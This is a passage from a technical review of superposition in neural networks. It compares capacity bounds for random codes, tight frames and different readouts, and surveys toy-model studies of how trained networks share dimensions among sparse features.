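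A random code does much better than this guarantee because its overlaps mostly cancel, but the number of active features, k, still appears in the exponent. With the threshold at one half, the condition d ≥ 8k ln m allows m to be as large as e^(d/8k). At a width of 4,096, that is e⁵¹² for a single active feature but only about 28,000 for 50. As noted earlier, m does not grow exponentially with d when features have a fixed frequency.

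In this kind of estimate, it is easy to treat the worst pair's overlap as typical. Suppose every pair among m features in d dimensions overlaps by √(8 ln m/d), the value suggested by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. If k overlaps add up with random signs, the interference stays below the signal only when k < d/(8 ln m). For 100 features in 100 dimensions, this allows only two active features, although perpendicular directions would allow all 100.

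The mistake is to treat the worst pair's overlap as the size of every overlap. If we only replace it with the typical overlap, 1/√d, the condition becomes k < d, which allows k to be too large because it doesn't account for how many readings could go wrong. Allowing for all m readings brings back the factor of ln m.

The mistaken estimate therefore has the same form as the correct bound, but its logarithm comes from the inflated overlaps instead of from allowing for m readings. If we start from those overlaps and then also allow for m readings, we count the logarithm twice, and the required width becomes 64k(ln m)². By that formula, a layer of width 4,096 with a million stored features couldn't support even one active feature, whereas the calculation in the previous section allowed about 45 with an average of one false positive.

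### Equiangular tight frames

An equiangular tight frame (ETF) is a tight frame whose overlaps all have the same size. The triangle is the simplest example in the plane. An ETF has the lowest possible mean squared overlap and the lowest possible coherence, so if better geometry helps at all, it should help here. The coherence equals the square root of the Welch value, or about 1/√d when m is much larger than d.

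*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* compares ETFs with random codes on a test in which the readout must correctly identify every possible set of up to k active features. Let μ be the size of each overlap in the ETF. An inactive feature's reading can rise from 0 to kμ if its overlaps with the k active features are all positive. An active feature's reading can fall from 1 to 1 − (k − 1)μ if its overlaps with the other k − 1 are all negative. A threshold can separate the two cases if (2k − 1)μ < 1, which allows k to be about half of √d. The paper proves that this limit is exact for real ETFs with more than d + 1 directions, because their positive and negative overlaps are balanced enough for both worst cases to occur.

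For codes with normally distributed components, the paper's theorem guarantees success only up to order √(d/ln m) active features. The loss comes from each feature's few largest overlaps, which exceed typical ones by a factor that grows with √(ln m). At a width of 4,096 with a million features, an ETF would handle any set of 32 active features, while the theorem guarantees only two for the random code. This guarantee is pessimistic, since a rough calculation from the largest values of a normal distribution suggests the random code would handle about six or seven.

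The fivefold gain applies to the worst set of active features. When features activate at random, the paper shows that tight frames with low coherence succeed with high probability up to order d/ln m active features, the same order as random codes. Equal overlaps still give a small advantage because they rule out the occasional large one. Suppose 50 of a million features are active and every overlap is 1/64 in size, with signs that behave like coin flips. The expected number of false positives is then about 0.6, compared with 3 for random codes. But errors rise so steeply with the number of active features that this advantage only allows about 55 active features instead of 50 for the same number of errors.

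Such codes are also hard to obtain. Real ETFs exist only for certain combinations of m and d, and never with more than d(d + 1)/2 directions. At a width of 4,096 that limit is about 8.4 million, so a code with a billion features couldn't be an ETF. Minimizing an average loss also does little to protect a network against combinations of features that almost never occur. It is therefore unsurprising that gradient descent, in the experiment by Frady and colleagues, reached the accuracy predicted for random vectors and then stopped improving.

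### Choosing which pairs overlap

The Welch bound limits only the average overlap, weighting every pair of features equally, so a network's overlap can be spread unevenly across pairs. For example, a layer of width 4,096 could store 8,192 features as antipodal pairs, with each pair on its own axis. This is a tight frame, and its mean squared overlap is half that of a random code. But if the features are independent and 50 are active, about 15% of inputs will contain both members of some pair, which cancel each other out. A random code of the same size would make an error on only about 2.5% of inputs. The paired code does worse despite its lower average overlap because all of its overlap is between the two members of each pair.

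If the two members of a pair never occur together, the same arrangement produces no errors, even though the geometry and the average overlap are unchanged. Most of what a trained network could gain over a random code must therefore come from things this comparison held equal, such as which features occur together and which matter most, or from a readout that makes better use of the vector.

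## How the readout changes the number of features recovered

Since rearranging the directions gains little, a layer that held far more features than the random-code bound allows would probably need a better readout than the single-step threshold that the bound assumes. Shi and colleagues distinguish four kinds of readout:

- A linear readout multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix and may add a constant to each result.
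- A linear readout with an activation function then passes each result separately through a nonlinear function, such as a ReLU or a threshold.
- Sparse optimisation searches for a small set of features whose directions add up to the vector.
- An unrestricted readout can be any function of the vector, so only the information in the vector limits it.

### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues' example, which stores two features as +1 and −1 in one dimension, shows why the readout matters. The layer holds h = f₁ − f₂, and a ReLU readout estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). If both features are active, they cancel and the readout misses both. If each is active independently with probability p, this happens with probability p², so the mean squared error on each feature is p². Dividing by the feature's variance, p(1 − p), gives the unexplained share of variance, p/(1 − p), which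 approaches zero as the features become rarer.

A linear readout fits a straight line to the same cases. To estimate f₁ correctly, the line would have to equal 1 at h = 1 and 0 at both h = 0 and h = −1, which is impossible for a straight line. The best linear fit is p + h/2, which explains exactly half of the variance of f₁. This fraction stays the same when the features are rarer, because the error shrinks in proportion to the variance.

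More powerful readouts improve very little on the ReLU here. The only ambiguous case is h = 0, where the best guess for f₁ is the probability that both features are active. At p = 0.01, guessing this instead of zero lowers the squared error by about 0.01%. The ReLU readout depends on the features never being negative. If the second feature could take the value −1, then h = 1 could come from either feature, and no readout could tell which.

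*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as being in linear superposition if a linear readout recovers it to a chosen tolerance, and in nonlinear superposition if only a nonlinear readout does. When the two features in this example are rare, they are in nonlinear superposition for any tolerance below one half.

The limit of one half is a special case of a more general one. A bound from Shi and colleagues implies that if m features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a linear readout of d dimensions explains at most d/m of their variance on average. For a million features at a width of 4,096, the limit is 0.4%. Yet, as we saw earlier, a readout with a threshold of 0.6 makes almost no mistakes on a random code of this size with 50 active features.

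Both figures are correct because they measure different things. The interference on each reading has a variance of about 0.012, small compared with a signal of 1, so a threshold removes nearly all of it. But each feature is active in only one input in 20,000, so its own variance is 0.00005. Without the threshold, small errors on all the other inputs add up to far more than that variance. With the threshold, about 0.04 readings per input are wrong, compared with 50 active features, and the share of variance explained rises above 99.9%.

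A low score from a linear regression is therefore poor evidence that a layer lacks a feature. A linear classifier, which applies a threshold to the same inner product, might detect the feature almost perfectly.

### One linear map for every input

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate two claims that people often treat as one, and ask what width is necessary for both to be true. The first is linear representation, the sum of scaled feature directions described earlier. The second is linear accessibility, which means that an inner product with a fixed vector, called a probe, gives each feature's value.

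Their strict criterion requires each of the m readings to be within ε of the correct value for every input with at most k nonzero features, with values between −1 and 1. They prove that a width of order k² log m is sufficient and that a width of order (k²/log k)·log(m/k) is necessary. The number of features can still grow exponentially with the width if k is fixed, but the width must grow almost as fast as k².

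The proof that order k² log m dimensions are enough uses a random code in which each feature is read along its own direction. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, then k active features can add at most ε to any reading, even if all their overlaps have the same sign. Overlaps in a random code are at most about √(4 ln m/d), and setting this equal to ε/k gives a width of about 4k² ln m/ε². With a million features, 50 of them active and ε = 1/2, the width is about 553,000 dimensions, or fewer than two features per dimension.

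The lower bound is harder to prove because the proof must cover every code and every choice of probes. Garg and colleagues start from the m × m table of inner products between probes and directions. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, since each probe has to respond to its own feature. Its rank is at most d, because all the vectors lie in d dimensions. Alon proved that a table with ones on the diagonal and entries below ε/k everywhere else must have rank at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log m. If d is smaller than that, at least one pair of features must interfere by more than ε/k.

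One such pair isn't enough to spoil a reading, so the proof applies Alon's theorem to smaller groups of features, showing that every group of about m/4k features must also contain an interfering pair. The features can then be represented as points in a graph, with a line between each interfering pair. Turán's theorem gives the minimum number of lines in a graph where every group of a given size contains at least one. Here that minimum is large enough that some probe must respond too strongly to at least 2k other features. At least k of these responses have the same sign, so activating those k features together makes the reading wrong by more than ε.

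### Separate directions for storing and reading

The lower bound also covers probes that differ from the feature directions, which can allow strange geometries. In an example from Garg and colleagues, the directions for "cat" and "happy" don't have to be perpendicular, as long as the probe for each feature is perpendicular to the direction of the other.

They then construct an extreme case from a set of nearly perpendicular directions, each used as its own probe. They add the same long vector to every direction, and a different long vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every probe. If the added vectors are ten times as long as the original ones, any two of the resulting directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.99, and each feature's probe is almost perpendicular to its own direction. With enough width, the readings are still accurate, because the added vectors contribute almost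 nothing to the inner products between probes and directions.

Overlap between learned directions is therefore not a direct measure of interference. Our earlier calculation, in which an average cosine of only 0.01 added 0.5 to every reading when 50 features were active, assumed that each feature's direction is also its probe. Probes perpendicular to the component that the directions share would remove the added 0.5.

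A probe can differ from its feature's direction only within limits. Garg and colleagues show that if all directions and probes have length 1 and the readings are nearly exact, each probe must nearly coincide with its own direction, and different features must have nearly perpendicular directions. Long probes also amplify any noise in the vector. In sparse autoencoders, the encoder weights act as probes and the decoder weights as directions, so the two can differ without either being wrong.

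### Why a bias and an activation function don't remove the cost

Garg and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no features, the quadratic lower bound still applies when the readout adds any bias to each reading and then applies any increasing activation function. A ReLU therefore doesn't avoid the bound for these features, even though it helped so much with two features in one dimension.

An increasing function preserves the order of the readings, so if its output separates inputs with a feature from inputs without it, some threshold on the original reading also separates them. A group of interfering features can still push the reading for an inactive feature above that threshold, or the reading for an active feature below it, and no function of that reading alone can correct the error.

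The ReLU did well in the two-feature example because the score was an average over inputs. The readout fails completely when both features are active, but such inputs are rare. Under a guarantee for every input with up to two active features, that failure would count in full, however rare it is.

### Searching for a sparse explanation

Compressed sensing avoids the quadratic width requirement by considering all the features together. Its best-known method, basis pursuit, picks the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all lists that reproduce the vector exactly. With a random code, a width of order k log(m/k) is enough for this method to recover exactly every input with at most k active features.

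If two different inputs, each with at most k active features, produced the same vector, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries, and the corresponding weighted directions would sum to zero. A sufficiently wide random code rules this out because it approximately preserves the length of every list of feature values with at most 2k nonzero entries, which is called the restricted isometry property. If squared lengths change by less than about 41%, basis pursuit always finds the right list. The condition applies to whole sums of directions, so it avoids the loss from assuming that every pair overlaps as much as the worst pair.

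*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a million features, 100 of them active. Sparse recovery needs a width of about 920 and linear recovery about 20,000, so a typical language-model width of 4,096 lies between the two. But both figures assume the unknown constants in the theorems equal 1, and the main lower bound for linear recovery requires the number of features, m, to exceed 5k³/ε², which is more than five million here. The figures therefore illustrate how the two widths grow but don't establish what a layer of width 4,096 can do. On typical inputs, a single-step threshold readout at that width makes only about seven mistakes among the million readings, by the calculation in the section on the signal-to-noise bound.

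An unrestricted readout needs even less width. With unlimited precision, one dimension could hold any number of yes-or-no features if we gave them the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and read the sum as a binary number. Finite precision rules this out for long lists, so the number of bits sets the limit. Identifying 50 active features among a million takes about 782 bits. If each dimension had 16 distinguishable levels, 196 dimensions would be enough in principle. A width of 4,096 is far above this minimum, although a practical readout might not be able to get close to it.

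### Typical inputs

The signal-to-noise bound also uses a plain linear readout, but the width it requires grows only as k log m because it covers one fixed set of active features rather than every set at once. The version Vompa proves allows any feature values between −1 and 1 and reserves part of the permitted error for noise in the vector. With no noise and ε = 1/2, it gives the earlier condition d ≥ 8k ln(2m/δ), where δ is the tolerated probability of failure.

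A network has one code and many inputs, so a theorem that fixes the code and draws the inputs at random would be more useful. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* proves one for the ReLU readout. Each feature is active independently with probability p, and the bias subtracts one half plus the average interference from each reading. A feature's output is then positive only if its reading exceeds the average interference by more than one half.

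The theorem applies to any code that covers the dimensions fairly evenly and has no large overlaps. For a tight frame of unit vectors with largest overlap μ, it guarantees that the readout identifies exactly the right features, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the average number of active features satisfies

k ≤ d · (1/(8 ln(2m/δ)) − μ/6)

When μ is very small, this gives a width of 8k ln(2m/δ), the same as in Vompa's theorem. The widths match because both proofs bound the chance that a sum of many small independent terms exceeds one half, and then add up the failure probabilities of all m readings.

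The term μ/6 significantly weakens the guarantee at practical widths. For a random code with a million features at a width of 4,096, the largest overlap is about 0.11, which makes the right-hand side negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The term arises because the proof allows for the largest overlap on every reading. The simulations described earlier show that this doesn't mean random codes fail at this width.

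The table compares these results for a million features and 50 active ones, with a 1% chance of failure where the guarantee allows one.

| Result | Readout | Inputs covered | Criterion | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed sensing | Sparse optimisation | Every input with at most k active features | Exact values | About 500, times an unknown constant |
| Garg and colleagues, sufficient width | Linear | Every input with at most k active features | Every reading within 1/2 | About 553,000 |
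| Garg and colleagues, necessary width | Linear, with any bias and increasing activation | Every yes-or-no input with at most k active features | Every feature classified correctly | About 6,300, times an unknown constant |
| Vompa | Linear | Any one input, with a randomly drawn code | Every reading within 1/2 | About 7,650 |
| *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* | Linear, with bias and ReLU | Random inputs with independent features and k active on average | Every feature classified correctly | About 10,200 for an equiangular tight frame |

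The results don't conflict, because some cover only typical inputs and others cover every input. There are about 10²³⁵ ways to choose 50 active features from a million. A guarantee for typical inputs allows 1% of these to fail, or about 10²³³, while a guarantee for every input allows none. For example, in a random code of width 7,650, the interference on a reading is typically about 0.08. But if we activate the 50 features that overlap most with one inactive feature, that feature's reading rises to about 2.4.

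An attacker could use such combinations to cause errors, so the worst-case results matter for how well a network resists attacks. They matter less for its average loss, unless the training data contain many of these combinations.

The table also shows that constants and the choice of code can matter as much as the power of k. An equiangular tight frame for a million features, if a suitable one exists, would handle every set of 50 active features at a width of about 9,700, only slightly more than Vompa's theorem requires for typical inputs. A random code would need roughly 180,000 dimensions to do the same, based on a normal-distribution estimate. The quadratic growth matters more as k increases. Going from 50 to 100 active features doubles the width in Vompa's theorem to about 15,300 but roughly quadruples the width of the tight frame to about 38,000.

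### Which guarantee the VSA bound gives

The VSA capacity bound is a typical-case result, like Vompa's theorem.

Thomas and colleagues had already proved both kinds of guarantee for random hypervectors. If no two hypervectors overlap by more than 1/(2k), a threshold at one half correctly decodes every set of up to k members. A random codebook meets this condition at a width d of order k² log m, which restricts the sets to sizes much smaller than √d. They consider this a serious practical limitation, so they also prove the weaker bound for one fixed set, described earlier.

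Garg and colleagues derive their sufficient width by essentially the same argument as the VSA guarantee for every set. Their main addition is the lower bound, which shows that neither a better code nor separate probes could do much better under that strict criterion. The bound does not lower the VSA estimate for typical inputs, so replacing k with k² would be a mistake when predicting a trained network's average performance.

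### Reading in several steps

An iterative readout reduces interference by subtracting the features it has already identified. It then reads what is left and corrects its first estimate.

In a random code with a million features, a width of 4,096 and 100 active features, a threshold of 0.7 produces about four false positives and three misses. Subtracting the directions of all the features marked as active leaves only the three missed directions and the negatives of the four false ones. This reduces the standard deviation of the interference from 0.156 to about 0.04. In a second reading, the missed features score near 1 and the false positives near −1, so the readout can correct all seven mistakes with near certainty. The second step roughly doubles the number of active features the code can handle without changing the directions.

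VSA researchers also use better decoders, which raise the information recovered from the 0.5 bits per dimension that Frady and colleagues calculated for the standard readout to the 1.4 that Kleyko and colleagues report. The random-code bound is therefore a limit on what a single-step readout can recover, and random codes can hold more.

A network could exceed the bound in the same way by spreading the decoding over several layers. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running vector, so a layer could subtract the features it has identified. This would help when too many features are active for one reading to be reliable but the first reading is still mostly right. If the first reading produces more errors than there are active features, subtracting its estimates increases the interference.

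The limited number of neurons is a larger obstacle. Garg and colleagues observe that a layer can apply only as many probes as it has neurons. At a width of 4,096, a layer with four times as many neurons as dimensions has 16,384 neurons, so with one neuron per feature it could check fewer than 2% of a million features. It would have to check only the features that later layers use, or share neurons between features, which raises the separate problem of computing in superposition.

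A network could also compensate for interference before it occurs. Vompa used gradient descent to adjust the strengths of the active features so that a single-step readout would separate them from the inactive ones. For example, if interference would reduce a reading from 1 to 0, the network could store that feature with a strength of 2. In his simulations, these adjusted sums were easier to decode than unadjusted ones. The method requires information about which features are active and how their directions overlap, and a layer that writes features into the vector may have some of it.

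### Evidence from trained networks

Vompa cites a theorem that transformers can implement a learned version of a standard iterative algorithm for sparse recovery, so they could decode iteratively. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but training on text might never produce them.

Training can find good codes and readouts when the task directly rewards recovering the features. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of linear maps to compress sparse features and then restore them, keeping only the k largest outputs. They tested the restored features from one network by using them to predict the activations of an independently trained network. The predictions were almost perfect when the width was above roughly k ln(m/k), and worse below it. So a single-step readout can do well near the width suggested by compressed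 sensing if it is trained together with the code. But the training used the true features as targets, the readout was given k, and the score measured average fit rather than whether every feature was correct.

Most of the evidence from language models concerns decoders that researchers attach to the model. A standard SAE encoder uses one linear map and an activation function, so it has the limits of a single-step readout. Vompa built an SAE that refines its first estimate by repeatedly reading the part of the activation that the estimate leaves unexplained. He compared it with a standard SAE and with one based on matching pursuit, which finds and subtracts one feature at a time. He allowed each SAE 32 active features and a dictionary four times the model's width.

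On activations from CLIP, a vision model, the standard SAE explained 70% of the variance. Sixteen rounds of refinement raised this to 76%, about the same as matching pursuit. On the language model Qwen3-4B, all the methods explained about 99.9% of the variance, so Vompa also measured how much the model's prediction loss rose when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. The loss rose by 0.100 for the standard SAE, 0.041 for matching pursuit, and 0.132 for the SAE with sixteen rounds of refinement. He attributes the difference to a few very large feature values in the language model, which matching pursuit can remove first. More steps therefore don't always help, and the best method depends on how the feature strengths are distributed.

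Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that the learned directions can be a bigger problem than the readout. They trained SAEs on artificial data and tested them on combinations of features that were absent from training. The SAEs failed, while an iterative search that used the true directions recovered the features almost perfectly at every size they tried. The same search did worse with the directions the SAEs had learned, because many of those directions were substantially wrong.

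They also tested sparse search on real activations, this time with a dictionary learned from the data. On Pythia-70M, a small language model, it was the only unsupervised method that improved classification over the raw activations. On Gemma-2-2B, it outperformed standard SAEs on all eight datasets.

These improvements are consistent with language models holding features too densely for a single-step readout to recover. They could equally mean that standard SAEs have poor encoders or dictionaries, since a better outside decoder would help in either case. To show that a model itself decodes over several layers, researchers would need to find a feature that the best single-step readout misses at one layer and show that later layers recover and use it.

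## Importance and frequency in learned codes

The random-code bound assumes that all feature vectors have the same length and that all readings share one threshold. A trained network can instead leave features out, give some features more space than others, and set a different length and bias for each. Most of what we know about how networks do this comes from a single small model, whose features are known because the experimenters generate the data.

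### The ReLU toy model

In the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, each of the m feature values in the input x is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The network compresses and restores x in two steps:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction wᵢ, and the same direction serves for storing feature i and for reading it. The vector b holds one bias per feature. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the average of

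L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Leaving a feature out increases the loss by the feature's importance times its variance, while storing more than d features causes interference. Without the ReLU, this interference always increases the loss by more than storing the extra features reduces it, so a linear network keeps the d most important features.

We can see what the ReLU changes by splitting the loss by the number of active features. When features are rare, most inputs with any active feature have only one. If only feature i is active, the reading of another feature j is wᵢ·wⱼxᵢ + bⱼ. A negative overlap does no harm, because the ReLU turns the negative reading into zero. A slightly negative bias also removes the interference from small positive overlaps, and the network can lengthen its vectors to offset the bias's effect on active features. Interference adds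 substantially to the loss only when overlaps are large and positive or when several features are active together.

### Dedicated, shared or dropped

Elhage and colleagues observed that a feature can have its own dimension, share one with other features, or not be represented. To map when each outcome occurs, they trained networks with two features and one dimension. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and the frequency of both features from active in every input to active in one in a hundred.

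The boundaries between the outcomes are easy to calculate. Suppose that each feature is active with probability p and that their importances are 1 and I. If the first feature gets the dimension, the second goes unread, which costs I(p/3 − p²/4). If the two features share it by pointing in opposite directions, errors occur only when both are active, as in the earlier example. Each output is then too low by the smaller of the two values, whose mean square is 1/6, so sharing costs (1 + I)p²/6. Sharing is therefore better than dropping the second feature when

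I > p/(2 − 2.5p)

and better than dropping the first when I is below the inverse of the right-hand side. Equally important features should share the dimension if each is active in fewer than 57% of inputs. If each is active in 10%, they should share unless one is more than about 17 times as important as the other. At 1%, the limit is nearly 200.

This calculation fixes the vectors' lengths at 1 and the biases at zero when features share a dimension. Elhage and colleagues compared the same three arrangements and found that their map resembled the one from trained networks. The changes are abrupt because the best solution switches from one arrangement to another where their loss curves cross. With three features in two dimensions, a sufficiently important feature can take one dimension while the other two share the second.

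Dropping a feature adds more to the loss when the feature is more important or more frequent, but only frequency makes it a source of interference. Suppose the two features have different frequencies, p₁ and p₂, both small. Dropping the second adds about I₂p₂/3 to the loss, while sharing adds about (I₁ + I₂)p₁p₂/6. The second feature's frequency cancels out when the two are compared, so whether to include it depends on how often the first feature is active.

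Rarity does count against a feature when features are packed so tightly that a single active one disturbs others. In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, for example, neighbouring directions have a positive overlap of about 0.31. Elhage and colleagues started with each of the five features active in 5% of inputs, then changed the frequency of one. When they made it more frequent, the others moved away from it. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer, until the pentagon collapsed into two opposed pairs and the network stopped representing the rare feature.

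A larger network had 20 features in five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. Sharing began among the less important features and gradually spread to the more important ones as all the features became rarer.

### Fractions of a dimension

We can measure this sharing with the feature capacity defined earlier, Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)², which Elhage and colleagues call a feature's dimensionality. It is 1 if no other direction overlaps with wᵢ, falls towards 0 as the overlaps grow, and is 0 for a feature with no vector.

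*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) proves that the capacities add up to at most d. Row i of the matrix G = WᵀW lists the inner products of wᵢ with every direction, so Cᵢ is the square of the row's i-th entry divided by the squared length of the row. After each row is scaled to length 1, Cᵢ is the square of its i-th entry.

G has rank at most d, so all the rows lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions. The component of a unit vector in this subspace along axis i is at most the length of that axis's projection onto the subspace, so Cᵢ is at most the square of that length. Over all m axes, these squared lengths sum to the dimension of the subspace, which is at most d.

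Scherlis and colleagues also show that total capacity reaches d only if the features split into mutually perpendicular groups and the vectors in each group form a tight frame. A single group can contain all the features and divide the d dimensions among them in any proportions, as long as no feature gets more than one dimension.

A random code with vectors of equal length gives each feature a capacity of about d/(m + d), for a total of about md/(m + d). With ten features per dimension, the total is 91% of the maximum. As with the Welch bound, rearranging the directions can add at most the remaining 9%, but training can change how much of the total each feature gets.

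Elhage and colleagues examined this division in networks with 400 equally important and equally frequent features in 30 dimensions. The capacities clustered at a few values that correspond to regular shapes:

| Capacity of each feature | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| 3/4 | Four features in three dimensions, as a tetrahedron |
| 2/3 | Three features in two dimensions, as a triangle |
| 1/2 | Two opposed features in one dimension |
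| 2/5 | Five features in two dimensions, as a pentagon |
| 3/8 | Eight features in three dimensions, as a square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) |

The shapes occupied perpendicular subspaces, so features in different shapes didn't interfere with each other. Pairs of features pointing in opposite directions were especially common, and the network used about half a dimension per feature over a wide range of frequencies. Elhage and colleagues warn that this geometry may be partly specific to the toy model.

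In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) looked at total capacity in 3,200 training runs with 1,024 equally important features and widths from 16 to 512. The total was close to d throughout, falling slightly short when the features were rarest. They also prove that if the total is exactly d, each direction must be an eigenvector of WWᵀ. Directions with different eigenvalues are then perpendicular, and those with the same eigenvalue form a tight frame. This agrees with the grouping result of Scherlis and colleagues and covers all the shapes in the table.

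A total close to d is still weak evidence that a network has separate groups, because a random code with no such groups can come within a few percent of the maximum when there are many features per dimension. For 1,024 features, a random code reaches about 98% of the maximum at a width of 16 and 67% at a width of 512.

### Equal marginal benefit

Scherlis and colleagues treat training as dividing a fixed budget of d dimensions among features. If giving a feature more capacity never raises the loss, and any division of the budget is possible, then at the best division every feature that shares dimensions must gain equally from a little more capacity. Otherwise, moving capacity from a feature that gains less to one that gains more would lower the loss. A feature gets a full dimension if its marginal benefit is still above this common level when its capacity reaches 1, and gets nothing if its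 marginal benefit is below that level at 0.

Whether features share dimensions depends on how the benefit of giving a feature more capacity changes as its share grows. It is better to spread capacity over many features when returns diminish, because the first fraction of a dimension then helps a feature more than the last. If returns increase, the better allocation gives full dimensions to a few features and nothing to the rest.

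To calculate the returns, Scherlis and colleagues used a network that squares its neurons' inputs instead of applying a ReLU. Its task is to compute a weighted sum of squared features, Σ vᵢxᵢ². They call vᵢ the feature's importance, although it is a coefficient in the target and not a weight in the loss. The features are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Let κ be their fourth moment, the average of xᵢ⁴. With the best vector lengths, the marginal benefit of capacity is

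2 · [(κ − 1)vᵢ / ((κ − 3)Cᵢ + 2)]²

The marginal return on Cᵢ falls as Cᵢ grows only if κ is greater than 3, so features share dimensions only above that value. At κ = 3, the fourth moment of a standard normal distribution, the marginal return is constant. Below 3 it increases with Cᵢ, and the network represents the d features with the largest coefficients and ignores the others.

Rare features have large fourth moments because their variance comes from a few large values. If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are uniform around zero, κ is 1.8/p. Features then share only when they are active in fewer than 60% of inputs. Among the features that share, the largest coefficient can be up to (κ − 1)/2 times the smallest. This limit is about 8.5 when p is 0.1 and 90 when p is 0.01.

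A feature gets a dimension to itself if its coefficient is at least (m − 1)/(d − 1) times that of all the others, however rare the features are. With ten features per dimension, this ratio is about ten.

The threshold of 3 applies only to this quadratic network. Scherlis and colleagues also trained ReLU networks and found a similar map, in which common features jump between no capacity and a full dimension while rare ones share. But in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, capacities stayed near one half over a large region. With six features in three dimensions, one feature could be orders of magnitude more important than the rest and still share a dimension. The budget argument applies to both networks, but the loss and the activation function determine how unequal features must be before one gets its own dimension.

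### Many identical features

The regular shapes matter less as networks grow. Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, trained the toy model on up to 8,192 equally frequent and equally important features. They let the storing and reading directions differ, and examined the table whose entry (i, j) gives the effect of feature j on the reading of feature i.

In large networks, this table had a strong diagonal, and its other entries looked like noise. With 512 features, each active in 4.5% of inputs, a typical network's diagonal entries were all near 1.29 and its biases near −0.18, both varying by only about 0.01. As the number of features grew, the interference on each reading approached a normal distribution with nearly the same variance for every feature. The loss then depended only on the common diagonal value, the common bias and the variance of the interference.

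For a diagonal value of 1, Cowsik and colleagues prove that the variance of the interference is at least (m/d − 1) times the variance of a single feature, which is again the Welch bound. To test whether any finer structure mattered, they built a tight frame from a Hadamard matrix, a table of +1s and −1s with perpendicular rows. The frame looks nothing like the trained weights, but after they tuned the scale and the bias, its loss essentially matched that of the trained networks.

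They also calculated how the loss depends on the width, d, when the features are rare. If d is far below the number of active features, k, the error is close to that of a network that always outputs zero. If d is far above k, the unexplained share of each feature's variance is of order k/d, apart from a logarithmic factor. This is the inverse square of the signal-to-noise ratio for random codes, √(d/k). Replacing the ReLU with another function applied to each reading separately can't change this order. Most of the remaining error comes from estimating the strengths of the active features, rather than from detecting which features are active.

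### The critical width

The solution of Cowsik and colleagues treats all features alike, but a narrow network does better by dropping some features, even when they are all identical. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, studied when this happens, using the toy model with equal importances and active values uniform between 0 and 2. Most of their experiments used 10,000 features, though the number ranged from 1,000 to 65,536. Each network started training as a random code of unit vectors, so every feature initially had a direction.

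With 10,000 features and 50 active on average, the narrower networks split the features into two groups during training. The vectors in one group shrank almost to zero, and those in the other kept substantial and nearly equal lengths. To count the represented features, Guo and colleagues used

r = (Σ|wᵢ|²)² / Σ|wᵢ|⁴

which equals r when r vectors have the same length and the rest are zero. The count was always greater than d, so even the networks that dropped features used superposition. It rose with the width until all 10,000 features had vectors, which was the case at a width of 350, or about 29 features per dimension.

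Their theory replaces the trained network with a simplified random code. In this code, r features have vectors of equal length and the rest have zero vectors. The interference is normally distributed with the lowest variance that the Welch bound allows, which is nearly the variance for random directions when r is much larger than d. They then choose the length, the bias and r to minimise the loss.

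Each represented feature adds to the interference on all the others, and this cost falls as the width grows. The cost of dropping a feature doesn't depend on the width. When both m/k and k are large, the two costs balance at a critical width of

d* ≈ c · k ln(m/k)

where c depends on how much the strengths of active features vary. For strengths uniform between 0 and 2, the theory's limiting formula gives c = 1, so d* is about 265 for 10,000 features with 50 active. When Guo and colleagues varied k, the critical widths grew as this formula predicts.

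The constant in the limiting formula is less reliable than the growth rate. According to the formula, the critical width should increase when strengths vary more, but in the experiments it decreased. Calculating the loss numerically, without the limiting approximations, reproduced the decrease.

The critical width scales like the width compressed sensing needs for exact recovery, but the toy network's readings are far from exact at that width. If 50 of 10,000 yes-or-no features were active in a random code of width 350, a readout with its threshold at one half would mark more than 900 inactive features as active. Reliable readings would need a width of about 2,500, seven times as large, according to the best-threshold formula from the signal-to-noise bound. A network trained to minimise squared error therefore gives vectors to far more features than a VSA designer could store at the same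 width.

### The loss on each side

Below the critical width, most of the loss comes from dropped features. It grows in proportion to k and depends only weakly on the width, since the network uses extra dimensions mainly to represent more features. If L₀ is the loss from dropping every feature, the limiting formulas combine to give

L/L₀ ≈ 1 − d/(2d*) for d below d*

L/L₀ ≈ d*/(2d) for d above d*

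At the critical width, the loss is still half of what it would be if the network stored nothing. The network represents a feature despite this remaining error because dropping it would add twice as much loss as the feature's own error does. At smaller widths, the network doesn't represent every feature because each additional one increases the errors on all the others.

Above the critical width, the loss falls as 1/d, a pattern researchers have also reported in language models. The loss now grows roughly as k², because doubling the number of active features doubles both the interference and the number of readings it distorts.

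The logarithm in these formulas comes from the biases. Nearly all features are inactive on any given input, so the network needs biases negative enough to suppress interference on thousands of readings. The same biases reduce the readings of active features. Longer vectors make up for this on average, but the correction is right for only one strength, so weak features come out too weak and strong ones too strong. For the strengths that Guo and colleagues used, the unexplained share of a feature's mean square is about

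½ · (k/d) · ln(1/p)

where p is the feature's frequency. With 50 of 10,000 features active at a width of 1,000, this is about 13%.

### How closely a random code fits

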